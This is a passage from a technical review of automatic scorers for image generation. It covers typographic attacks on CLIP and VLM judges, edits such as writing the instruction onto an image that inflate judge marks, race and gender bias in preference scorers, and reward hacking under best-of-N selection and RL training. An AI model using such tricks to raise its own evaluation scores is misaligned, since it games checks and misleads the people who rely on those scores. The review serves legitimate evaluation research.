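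Across 99 models of the CLIP type, the written word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The accuracy of OpenAI's largest public CLIP model in the test fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. The training data made a large difference. With the word present, a slightly smaller OpenAI model scored 40.1%, while a model with the same architecture but different training images scored 74.7%. Computer-printed words on the note usually lowered accuracy more than handwritten ones, and they are closer to what a generator can produce.

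Vision-language models inherit part of the weakness. The LLaVA models in the test all used OpenAI's CLIP encoder. When the written word was present, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions chose the right object only 58% of the time. The 34-billion version was right 85% of the time, so a larger language model made up for much of the encoder's error. GPT-4o reached 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 91.1%.

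In these photographs, the wrong word lowers the score of the right answer. When the score is used as a reward, a generator can benefit from the same effect. A picture with the wrong number of animals may score well if the requested number is written on it, as happened with LLaVA in Black and colleagues' training experiment. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) found that attacks succeed more often when CLIP already rates the attack word as similar to the image. Writing the prompt into a picture might therefore raise the score most when the picture already nearly matches the prompt.

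Vision-language models from 2026 read ordinary text well, but they still miss text that people can see. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images for *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, each with two phrases in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people read the outlined phrase in 99.7% of the images and the shaded one in 96.3%. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read most of the outlined phrases, but none read more than 1% of the shaded ones. A prompt that told the models exactly how to look for the shaded phrase didn't improve their results.

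When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines vanished and every model read at least 93% of the shaded phrases. The models can evidently recognise the soft letters, but sharp edges in the same place stop them from doing so. The experiment used one style of lettering and tested only transcription. A judge with this limitation might still give full marks to a picture whose blurred lettering a person would notice at once.

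### Changes that raise a VLM judge's marks

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested graded scores in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. They generated 500 images with DALL-E 3, 100 in each of five categories, and deliberately made many of them depart from their instructions. Eight vision-language models then scored how well each image matched its instruction, before and after a manipulation that left the scene unchanged.

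Three of the eight manipulations added text: the words "Reference Image", a keyword from the instruction, or the whole instruction. The other five brightened the image, changed its mid-tones through gamma correction, added a black border, drew boxes around the main objects, or applied a beauty filter to faces. The table gives average marks for indoor scenes, one of the two categories where marks moved most.

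| Judge | Original | Brighter | Instruction written on image | Black border | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.89 | 1.85 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 1.29 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.00 | 3.17 | 2.98 | 2.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.34 | 1.42 |

Writing the instruction on the image worked most reliably. It raised the average score from each of these five judges in all five categories, by 3% to 17% in most cases and by more than 100% for LLaVA in two categories. The largest percentage increases started from very low scores. For example, LLaVA's average for animals rose 109.6%, from 0.83 to 1.74.

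Hwang and colleagues' claim that the judges consistently inflate scores is too strong for several of the manipulations. GPT-4o gave higher average marks in only 68% of the combinations of category and manipulation. Boxes lowered GPT-4.1-mini's marks for illustrations by 8%, and the beauty filter lowered GPT-4o's marks for pictures of people by 8.3%. Many of the other changes are only a few hundredths of a mark, and the results have no margins of error. The evidence is much stronger for the written instruction than for brightness or gamma correction.

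GPT-4o's results also show that resistance to typographic attacks in one format may not carry over to another. In the sticky-note test, it named the right object almost every time despite the misleading word. But when it judged indoor scenes, the average score it gave rose by 44% if the instruction was written on the picture. A model can choose between "clock" and "taxi" by looking only at the object, whereas a score for overall fit allows partial credit, and GPT-4o may give some of that credit for the written instruction.

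Hwang and colleagues then tried to protect GPT-4.1-mini by changing its prompt. In one version they warned it to ignore superficial changes that don't affect how well the image fits the instruction, and in another they asked it to reason step by step. Across four categories, the gain from a written instruction was 5.8% with the standard prompt, 5.3% with the warning and 6.0% with reasoning. Reasoning cut the black border's gain from 10.4% to 7.4%, but boxes, which had slightly lowered the score, now raised it by 4.1%. The boxes may have directed the model's reasoning to objects that it then counted as correct.

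Asking the model to compare images instead of scoring them didn't solve the problem either. Hwang and colleagues generated two sets of images with the same settings and had GPT-4.1-mini choose between them, showing each pair in both orders. In four of the five categories, the first set won no more often than the second. After they manipulated only the first set, it won more often in all four. Combining two manipulations raised scores further, though by less than the sum of the separate gains.

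These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the gains don't apply to current models. The same method can be used to test current models, and it needs only a fixed set of images and some simple edits.

### When more detail costs points

The scorers can also score good images too low. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025), Ba, Zhang and colleagues describe a "scoring paradox". They had a language model rewrite short prompts into detailed ones and generated images from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The images from the refined prompts had richer detail, but five scorers gave them lower average scores. Only the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, gave them higher ones.

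| Scorer | Images from basic prompts | Images from refined prompts | Refined image chosen in a separate test of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 | 52.8% |
| BLIP image-text matching | 0.831 | 0.757 | 58.3% |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 | 75.4% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 | 77.8% |

Ba and colleagues explain the fall through an analogy with information theory. They treat the CLIP score of an image $v$ for a text $t$ as roughly

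$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}},$$

where $I(v;t)$ is the information that the image and the text share, and $I(v)$ and $I(t)$ are the amounts in each. Take a prompt with 10 units of information and a plain image with 16, of which 8 are shared. The score is 0.63. A richer image might have 25 units and share 9 of them. It expresses more of the prompt than the plain one, but its score is only 0.57, because the extra detail increases the denominator. CLIP's cosine isn't actually a ratio of information, so this is an illustration of how such a penalty could arise, with no proof that it does.

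The paradox is clearest for CLIP and BLIP. Scores from HPSv2 and PickScore, which developers tuned on human choices, fall only slightly. In the separate test of pairs, the refined images should have been easy to recognise as better, because they came from newer generators and the competing images came from an older collection of human preferences. PickScore still chose the refined image only three times out of four.

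Ba and colleagues also assume that the refined images are better. They labelled them as preferred by construction, and the main text reports no test in which people compared refined with basic images. Some of the lower scores may even be right, because a rewritten prompt can add objects that the user never asked for, and those additions should lower a score for fit to the original prompt. If the penalty is real, a generator trained on such a score would learn to leave backgrounds bare, which is harder to notice than garish colour.

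### Race and gender

A preference scorer learns from people's choices, and those choices may reflect who appears in the picture. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias at the End of the Score*, a 2026 study from Princeton and Harvard, tested this on sets of images that show matching people who differ mainly in apparent race and gender. For each scorer and prompt, they fitted

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender}) + \text{error}.$$

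If a scorer measured only quality and fit to the prompt, the three coefficients after $\beta_0$ should be close to zero, but many were not. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". This suggests a preference for images of White people, whatever the prompt describes. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model's probability of answering "yes", instead ranked images of White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

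Gender mattered most when the prompt named an occupation. The scorers tended to give male faces higher scores for jobs held mostly by men, according to United States labour statistics, and female faces higher scores for jobs held mostly by women. Male faces also scored higher for many jobs in which women are the majority, but the reverse did not happen. The effect was weaker in a set of images that showed uniforms and workplaces, probably because these gave the scorers other evidence about the job.

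Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their images aren't perfectly matched. Some also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, which could explain part of a gap in scores. One-word prompts about character may also be unlike anything in the scorers' training data. But the same broad patterns appeared in three separate collections of images, so a quirk of one collection is unlikely to explain them.

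GRPO training can magnify a scorer's consistent racial or gender bias when it divides by the group's standard deviation. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" leaves race and gender open, so the images in a group will often differ in both, even when they are equally good.

### Which weaknesses a generator could reach

A generator has to produce its images through its own weights, so it can't set every pixel freely as an attacker can. The fooling image of Freiberger and colleagues scored 0.23 more than the real *Mona Lisa* on that painting's title. By the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$, a lead of that size makes an image about ten billion times more common than it would otherwise be. But noise-like patterns of this kind are presumably much rarer than one in ten billion among the outputs of a generator that learned from photographs and artwork, so they would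 remain rare. Bright pictures and pictures with words in them are already common, so a far smaller lead could make them dominant.

Freiberger and colleagues also ran an attack under conditions closer to a generator's. They used no gradients and searched only among images that can come out of Stable Diffusion's decoder, the network that turns the generator's compact internal representation into pixels. To find a single fooling image, an evolutionary algorithm proposed about 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds, or roughly 560,000 in all. That image scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on the ten titles, at best slightly above the real paintings and well below the 0.54 reached by using gradients to adjust pixels directly.

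Even this search had fewer constraints than training, because it could choose any internal representation and skipped the denoising network. Training has the advantage that what the generator learns from one image carries over to the next. A generator may therefore never find a weakness that an attacker found quickly. It may also settle on one that no tester thought to look for, because Hwang and colleagues chose their eight manipulations by hand.

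## Steering and selecting images by score without retraining

A scorer's errors can affect images even when the generator's weights stay fixed. Guidance, searches over the starting noise and best-of-N selection all apply the score to one image at a time, but they differ in how easily they reach an image the scorer overrates.

### CLIP guidance against classifier-free guidance

An early case is *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), in which OpenAI researchers trained a 3.5-billion-parameter diffusion model and compared two ways of making its pictures follow the prompt more closely.

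CLIP guidance shifts every denoising step in the direction that raises CLIP's match between image and text:

$$\hat\mu(x_t \mid c) = \mu(x_t \mid c) + s\,\Sigma(x_t \mid c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance that the generator predicts for the step, and $s$ is the guidance scale. Nichol and colleagues trained their own CLIP models on noisy images because the public ones had been trained only on clean images.

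Classifier-free guidance needs no second network. In a further round of training, Nichol and colleagues replaced 20% of the captions with empty text, so the generator learned to predict the noise both with and without a prompt. At each step the program computes both predictions and extrapolates from one through the other:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t \mid \emptyset) + s\,\big(\epsilon(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon(x_t \mid \emptyset)\big).$$

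With $s = 1$ this is ordinary sampling. A larger $s$ exaggerates the prompt's effect. The method steers sampling towards images to which the generator assigns a much higher probability with the prompt than without it, and it uses no outside score.

Nichol and colleagues then raised both guidance scales and compared the results at 64 by 64 pixels. CLIP guidance reached much higher CLIP scores than classifier-free guidance at the same Fréchet Inception distance. Two other comparisons of fidelity with diversity, which didn't use CLIP, favoured classifier-free guidance almost throughout. One CLIP model steered the images and another scored them, although half of the steering model's training data came from the same collection. Whatever raised the score therefore carried over from one CLIP model to another.

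To decide which measure to trust, the researchers showed people pairs of 256 by 256 pixel images and asked which looked more like a photograph or which fitted the caption better. They collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and ran each method at the guidance scale people had liked best in an earlier round. The results are Elo ratings, where a lead of $D$ points means an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$.

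| Sampling method | Fit to caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

By these ratings, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 71% of the time on photorealism and 62% of the time on fit to the caption. CLIP score ranked the two methods in the opposite order, even though it is supposed to measure fit to the caption.

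Nichol and colleagues hypothesized that CLIP guidance finds adversarial examples for the CLIP model that does the scoring. The human ratings match what this hypothesis predicts, but CLIP guidance may also have drawn visible things that CLIP overrates, and nobody checked whether small pixel changes were responsible. The rise in CLIP score exaggerated the improvement but did reflect a real one, mainly in how well the images matched their captions. Against unguided images, CLIP guidance would win about 69% of comparisons on fit to the caption but only about 52% on photorealism.

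### A small study with the opposite result

*VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) starts from a random internal code for an image generator called VQGAN and adjusts the code for 400 steps to raise the image's CLIP similarity with the prompt. Gradients from a single image were too noisy, so the method averages them over many cropped, flipped and recoloured copies. Patches of unwanted texture often still remained, so it also penalises large code values to suppress them.

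The VQGAN-CLIP paper reports a study in which people rated, from 1 to 5, how well images fitted 12 prompts. The study compared VQGAN-CLIP with the public version of GLIDE, which has 300 million parameters and was trained on filtered images, because OpenAI had refused the researchers access to the full model. GLIDE's images averaged 3.3 with CLIP guidance and 2.3 with classifier-free guidance, while VQGAN-CLIP's averaged 4.6.

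The individual ratings support the direction of this result. CLIP guidance scored higher on ten prompts and tied on two. Six of the ten leads were between 1.3 and 2.2 points, but three were only 0.1 or 0.2. Every average is a multiple of one-sixth of a point, which suggests six ratings per image, so the smallest leads could come from one rater scoring one image a point higher.

The two studies reached opposite results on fit to the prompt, but they tested different generators on different prompts, so the results don't contradict each other. Nichol and colleagues used captions of everyday photographs, while Crowson and colleagues chose their own prompts, including "a forest rendered in low poly". Classifier-free guidance can only amplify what the generator has already learned, and a small generator trained on filtered images may have learned little about such styles. A CLIP model with broader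 training could then add information the generator lacks. Crowson and colleagues also showed the best of five images for GLIDE, which hides how often each method failed.

The 2022 ratings did not measure photorealism, where CLIP guidance did worst in the earlier study. Crowson and colleagues told raters to put a good-looking image that missed the prompt below a worse-looking one that matched it. Their results are therefore evidence that CLIP guidance can make images match their prompts better, but a loss of image quality would barely have affected the ratings.

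### Optimising the starting noise

Searching over the starting noise does not change the denoising steps, so the frozen generator still produces the whole image. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) made this practical by using generators that turn noise into an image in a single step, so the gradient passes through the generator only once. Generating an image takes 20 to 50 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for DOODL, the earlier method of this kind.

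For a generator $G$, a prompt $c$ and starting noise $\varepsilon$, ReNO climbs the gradient of

$$\sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(G(\varepsilon,c),\,c\big) + K(\varepsilon), \qquad K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\lVert\varepsilon\rVert - \frac{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2}{2}.$$

The four scorers $R_i$ are CLIP score, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, with weights $\lambda_i$. The program takes 50 steps and returns the image with the highest total reward from any of them.

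The second term, $K$, keeps the noise close to its typical length. In $d$ dimensions, random Gaussian noise almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$, and $K$ peaks at $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert = \sqrt{d-1}$. SDXL-Turbo, one of the generators in the study, starts a 512-pixel image from 16,384 random numbers, so the peak is at about 128. Noise that is 5% too long lowers $K$ by about 40.

The regulariser $K$ depends only on the length of the noise array as a vector. An array with all its nonzero values in one corner gets the same $K$ as an ordinary array of equal length, although random sampling would never produce it. The search can therefore move in any direction, including towards images that the scorers overrate. Eyring and colleagues also rely on the small number of steps, and write that finding the true optimum would be undesirable.

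The table shows why, with results from their tests of single scorers on SD-Turbo. A visual question-answering model checked whether objects had the right colours, and the LAION aesthetic predictor rated the look of the image.

| Score used in the search | Correct colours | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 5.647 |
| CLIP score | 0.663 | 5.475 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 5.611 |
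| PickScore | 0.634 | 5.711 |
| All four | 0.783 | 5.704 |

Raising CLIP score alone improved the colours but made the images less attractive by the other measure. ImageReward shows the same trade-off, more weakly. Its large gain on colours warrants some caution because both ImageReward and the model that checked the colours build on BLIP and may share errors.

A smaller test on 50 prompts per category compared CLIP score with how well images matched their prompts. Searching with CLIP score alone raised it from 0.362 to 0.483 and colour accuracy from 60% to 70%. Searching with all four scorers raised CLIP score only to 0.437 but colour accuracy to 82%, so past some point a higher CLIP score no longer meant a better match.

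Paid raters preferred SD-Turbo's images from ReNO's combined search to its images without ReNO 77% of the time. Eyring and colleagues warn that such ratings can be noisy. They didn't ask people about images from the single-scorer searches, so it's unknown whether people would also find the CLIP-only images less attractive. With ReNO, images from different starting noise became less alike, with average similarity falling from 0.77 to 0.71, so this form of steering didn't cause the loss of variety that often follows training.

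*Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (Becker, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the scorer with a CLIP model that reads the generator's internal representation instead of pixels. This cut running time by 21% with about the same benchmark results, but benchmarks can't show whether it made the search easier or harder to fool.

### Picking one image out of sixteen

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) is the most careful test of best-of-N selection, comparing it with reinforcement learning (RL) on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each of 398 prompts, Bhatnagar generated 16 images with the unmodified model, asked a VLM, InternVL3.5-8B, whether each image showed what the prompt described, and kept the image with the highest probability of "yes". Bhatnagar compared this image with a single image from the public Flow-GRPO version of the same generator, which was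 trained with RL on a detector-based reward for objects, counts, colours and positions.

An image counted as correct only if it passed two automatic judges, neither of which was used to select images. One was another VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered separate questions about each part of the prompt. The other was an object detector followed by a colour check on each object, much like the reward used in training. Bhatnagar fixed the main test before generating any test images.

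On that test, a single image from the unmodified generator was correct 41.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the best of 16 and 68.0% for a single image from the RL-trained generator. Selection was 9.3 points behind RL (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). With the detector alone, the gap was 9.6 points. With the VLM judge alone, selection was 2.0 points ahead, but the interval included zero (−0.7 to 4.8).

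Because the answer depended on the judge, Bhatnagar had people label the images. Two researchers not otherwise involved in the study did most of the labelling, without knowing which model had made each image. They agreed on 98 of 100 images that both had labelled. A second check used a new random sample of images and followed a plan written beforehand. The table gives the accuracy of selection minus that of RL, in percentage points.

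| Who judged | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| People | −5.5 (−10.3 to −0.8) | −6.5 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
| Both automatic judges | −10.1 (−14.8 to −5.3) | −10.1 (−14.6 to −5.3) |
| Detector | −10.8 (−15.6 to −6.0) | −10.3 (−15.1 to −5.5) |
| VLM judge | +0.5 (−3.3 to +4.3) | +3.5 (−0.3 to +7.5) |

People found a real gap, about half the size of the detector's in the first check. The second check is stronger evidence because the first is not significant after correction for multiple tests. A larger picker with 38 billion parameters narrowed the gap to 2.3 points in the second check, with an interval from 7.0 points behind to 2.5 ahead. Part of that improvement may be luck, since the larger picker was less than one point better over all possible draws when scored by the automatic judges.

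Nearly all of the gap came from the 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. On these, selection trailed RL by 37 and 39 points in the two human checks. On the other 319 prompts, selection led by about 2 points both times, with intervals that included zero. A better picker can't help much with positions because the generator so rarely gets them right. A person who looked through up to eight of the generator's images per prompt found a correct one for only 52% of the position prompts, while a single RL image was correct for 92%.

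### Why a similar judge misses the picker's errors

The VLM judge passed 95% of correct images in the first check, both for images the picker chose and for RL images. It also passed 35% of the wrong images the picker chose, but only 19% of the wrong RL images.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how selection can cause this. Suppose all 16 images for a prompt are wrong, and each has a 10% chance of containing an error that the picker overlooks. The chance that at least one does is

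$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81.$$

The picker will choose such an image if there is one. A judge that overlooks the same errors would pass the chosen image 81% of the time, while a judge with unrelated weaknesses would pass it only 10% of the time. Both judges have the same error rate on random images, so testing them on random images wouldn't reveal this difference.

Bhatnagar's VLM judge falls between these extremes, and changing the model didn't solve the problem. The table gives the share of wrong images each judge passed in the first and second checks.

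| Judge | Wrong images chosen by the picker | Wrong RL images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35% and 41% | 19% and 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33% and 36% | 15% and 8% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32% and 36% | 18% and 10% |
| Detector | 14% and 17% | 9% and 7% |

The picker and the Qwen judges share a language model family, but Idefics3, which is outside it, was fooled at almost the same rate. Raising the main judge's threshold didn't help either, as the judge still passed 40% of the picker's wrong choices in the second check.

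The detector had the opposite bias. In the first check, it passed 90% of the correct RL images but only 79% of the correct images chosen by the picker. Most of the difference came from its colour check, which used the same CLIP classifier as the training reward. Replacing that classifier with one trained elsewhere reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Bhatnagar suggests that RL may have taught the generator to use colours that are easy for such checks to classify, but didn't test this. A judge can therefore favour the trained generator when it is similar to the training reward, or selection when it is similar to the picker.

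### How far selection can go wrong

Best-of-N only chooses among $N$ ordinary samples, so it can't make any image more than $N$ times as likely as before. Suppose the scorer gives its highest marks to a kind of garish picture that the generator produces once in 1,000 images. With $N = 16$, at least one such picture will appear and be selected for 1.6% of prompts, however large the scorer's error. Following the scorer's gradient can lead directly to such a picture, or to one that random sampling would almost never produce.

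Bhatnagar's results fit this limit. Accuracy over all prompts was still rising at $N = 32$. It peaked earlier, at $N = 20$, only on prompts with objects unfamiliar to the training reward, and then fell by just 0.6 points. The chosen images had an average aesthetic score of 5.45 in the first check, the same as random images from the unmodified generator. Even picking images by CLIP score raised accuracy from 41% to 47%.

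CLIP selection also did little harm in the older GLIDE study, where Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with OpenAI's earlier DALL-E. Selection made DALL-E's images fit their captions better, cutting GLIDE's win rate on caption fit from 83% to 71% at one sampling setting and from 80% to 69% at another. It had no consistent effect on realism. GLIDE's win rate on photorealism fell from 91% to 89% at the first setting and rose from 84% to 87% at the second.

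With a modest $N$, selection mainly inflates the reported gain. The VLM judge overstated selection's performance relative to RL by 6 points in one check and 10 in the other, but the chosen images were still better than random ones. On 80 of the 398 prompts, a person judged 75% of the chosen images correct, compared with 57.5% of random images from the unmodified generator. The lower aesthetic scores in ReNO and the leftover textures in VQGAN-CLIP suggest that gradient steering did more damage to the images, at least when CLIP was the only scorer. That comparison is indirect, because none of these experiments tested both methods with the same generator and scorer and had people judge the results.

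The protection also weakens as $N$ grows. Bhatnagar cites an experiment in which a VLM chose among 2,048 images per prompt from the generator SANA 1.5. With that many candidates, the garish picture that appears once in 1,000 images would be among them for 87% of prompts.

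## Training against CLIP-based scores

Best-of-N selection can return a garish picture only if the unmodified generator makes one. Training removes that limit because every update changes how often the generator makes such pictures. Suppose one in 1,000 images is garish and earns an inflated score, and each round of training raises the odds of such an image by 10%. After 73 rounds, about half of all images would be garish. At the 256 images per round that Black and colleagues used, this would take fewer than 19,000 images.

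### Painterly style

In 2023, Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO, using the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. Each prompt named one of 45 common animals. Over the course of training, the generator shifted from naturalistic images to artistic drawings.

The predictor's form helps explain this. It is a linear function of the image's CLIP vector $f(x)$,

$$r(x) = w\cdot f(x) + b,$$

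where $w$ and $b$ come from fitting human ratings. The score rises fastest in the direction $w$, whichever animal the picture shows. Because most of the highest-rated images were artwork, $w$ probably points from photographs towards artwork, and training moves every picture that way.

Clark and colleagues found the same preference without training a generator. They tried many prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompt whose images had the highest aesthetic score asked for an oil painting of the animal with cinematic lighting and golden-hour light.

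It's unclear whether the drawings count as reward hacking. The raters did give artwork high marks, and the prompt "wolf" doesn't ask for a photograph, so the generator may have learned what people like. But the ratings don't show that people prefer a drawing of a wolf to a photograph of one. Someone might give a skilled painting a 9 and a dull snapshot a 4, yet still prefer a good wildlife photograph to a generic drawing. A predictor that had learned to associate artwork with high marks would get that last comparison wrong. Asking people to compare images from before and after training could settle the question, but Black and colleagues report no such comparison.

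The drawings published in the DDPO paper don't show the end point of training. The researchers knew of no general way to prevent overoptimisation, so for each method they looked through the saved versions of the generator and picked the last one before the images began to deteriorate. According to Clark and colleagues, the aesthetic results first published for DDPO came from faulty code, and a corrected run reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images.

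Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, repeated this kind of training on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They scored the images with NIQE, which estimates how far an image's fine-scale statistics differ from those of natural photographs. DDPO raised the score from 4.13 to 6.97 (lower is better). This fits a shift from photographs to drawings, but NIQE can't separate a change of style from a loss of quality, because a good drawing also differs from a photograph.

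### Colour and lighting

Training on HPSv2 tends to produce stronger colours. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 45 animal prompts separately with the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2, and the three resulting generators made quite different images. Those from the HPSv2 run were generally more colourful and less photorealistic.

In a larger run on more varied prompts, the average HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.354. SDXL, a larger and newer generator, scored only 0.277 without such training. Tuning the old generator therefore raised the score more than ten times as much as switching to SDXL did, and it is hard to believe that image quality improved by that much more. When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore instead, the HPSv2 score rose to 0.287, a gain about a fifth as large. Even that gain may not be entirely real, because the two scorers started from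 the same CLIP model and may share errors.

The scores by type of prompt also fit the loss of photorealism. Before training, prompts for photographs had a slightly higher average HPSv2 score than the other three types. Afterwards they had the lowest, at 0.348, compared with 0.355 or 0.356 for animation, concept art and paintings.

*Step Back to Move Forward* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger flow model from Black Forest Labs, with DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method similar to Flow-GRPO. One run used HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, as the reward, and another used PickScore. In the HPSv2.1 run, the images developed abnormal lighting, exaggerated highlights and too much contrast between neighbouring areas.

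| Scorer | Before training | Trained on HPSv2.1 | Trained on PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.305 | 0.359 | 0.323 |
| PickScore | 0.230 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| CLIP score | 0.388 | 0.362 | 0.376 |
| ImageReward | 1.127 | 1.273 | 1.162 |
| HPSv3 | 13.683 | 14.400 | 12.626 |

In the HPSv2.1 run, PickScore and CLIP score fell, while ImageReward and HPSv3 rose. Either ImageReward and HPSv3 did not detect the odd lighting, or they gave more weight to real improvements elsewhere in the images.

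The same method did less visible harm to a weaker generator. Wu and colleagues also trained Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, on HPSv2, using only its first frame as an image. All five scores rose, with HPSv3 going from 5.0 to 10.3. One possible explanation is that a weak generator can raise its score through many real improvements, whereas a strong one has fewer left to make and gains more from the scorer's errors. The two generators also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

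### Fine texture

In the PickScore run, the images became too dark overall and filled with high-frequency texture, meaning detail that changes over a few pixels, such as grain. But the outlines of objects stayed blurry, and their structure was hard to make out.

HPSv2 and PickScore both started from the CLIP model OpenCLIP-H, but the human choices behind them came from different sources, according to Clark and colleagues. For HPSv2, annotators compared images that a wide range of generators made from photo captions and users' prompts. For PickScore, visitors to a web app generated pairs of images from their own prompts and chose between them. The two scorers' different effects therefore probably come more from the human choices or the tuning than from CLIP itself. No experiment here removed part of either dataset to find out which choices were responsible.

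The descriptions of lighting and texture come from sample images in which Wu and colleagues marked the problem areas. They were presenting a competing method, RA-GRPO, so they had an interest in showing where DanceGRPO fails. Average brightness, local contrast and fine detail are easy to measure across thousands of images, and those measurements would have been stronger evidence than a few examples.

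For some of the images made during training, RA-GRPO steps back to a noisier state partway through, denoises again, and trains the generator to reach the corrected result directly. When people compared randomised pairs covering 360 samples, they preferred RA-GRPO to DanceGRPO on all three questions they were asked.

| Question | RA-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| Fit to the prompt | 73.12% |
| Image quality | 69.35% |
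| Aesthetic preference | 67.91% |

None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of samples out of 360, so each pair probably had several ratings. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error, but leads of this size are unlikely to be due to chance if the ratings were reasonably independent.

The study supports RA-GRPO more than it supports the claim of reward hacking. It didn't include the original FLUX.1-dev, so it can't show whether people liked the images less after DanceGRPO training than before. RA-GRPO, which people preferred, also had the higher average reward, 0.378 against 0.359 when both methods trained on HPSv2.1 and 0.241 against 0.239 on PickScore. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a higher score always meant more hacking. Wu and colleagues write that their images look more natural despite slightly lower reward scores. That may be true of the examples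 they show, but it isn't true of these averages.

There is less evidence on using plain CLIP score as a training reward. Clark and colleagues briefly tried it with the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The CLIP score rose, but image quality degraded after many training steps. They illustrate the degradation with sample images but don't measure it, so the test doesn't establish which image feature CLIP scored too highly.

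One explanation for excess texture is that training rewards the last denoising steps too much. Yan and colleagues argue that the main structure is largely fixed by then, so further optimisation mostly exaggerates local detail. This is not the whole explanation, because Clark and colleagues trained a generator through only its final step and found changes much broader than texture. All 50 steps use the same weights, so what the generator learns from the last step also alters the earlier ones. When the researchers used the new weights for only the last few steps, the images barely changed. Substantial changes appeared only when they used them for at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

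### Sameness

A generator can lose variety by making nearly identical images for one prompt, or by giving images for different prompts the same style. Clark and colleagues saw the first problem when they trained a generator on the aesthetic predictor's scores. The images improved at first, but eventually the generator made very similar high-scoring pictures regardless of the starting noise.

The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so the same image scores highest for every prompt. Training against it should therefore produce a single style across prompts. PickScore and HPSv2 compare the image with the prompt, so the highest-scoring image can differ between prompts. Even so, Clark and colleagues found that overfitting to either reduced both diversity and photorealism.

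They tried to restore variety by adding a reward for differences between images in the same training batch. One version used the distance between pixel values, and the other used LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to a person. Neither worked well. A large weight on LPIPS made the images in a batch more varied, but their aesthetic scores fell and many were overly stylised. The added term is itself an automatic score, and exaggerated styles may be an easy way to raise it.

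Yan and colleagues measured the loss of variety at similar aesthetic scores. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, stopped each when its aesthetic score was close to 6.0, and evaluated the images with other measures. The table includes DDPO, two related methods, DPOK and TDPO, and Yan and colleagues' own method, SGPO, which changes the reward during denoising. A higher LPIPS value means more variety.

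| Generator | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP score | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.280 | 0.243 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.266 | 0.239 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 21.12 | 0.271 | 0.242 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.261 | 0.232 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.653 |

All the aesthetic scores are within about 0.1 of one another, but the loss of variety ranges from none to a fifth. The training method therefore affects how much variety a model loses for a given gain in score. Under TDPO, PickScore hardly changed while variety fell sharply, so anyone tracking only PickScore would have missed the damage. HPSv2 fell under all seven methods, although only slightly under the best of them. As with RA-GRPO, the researchers were comparing their own method with others, and other teams might have tuned the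 competing methods differently.

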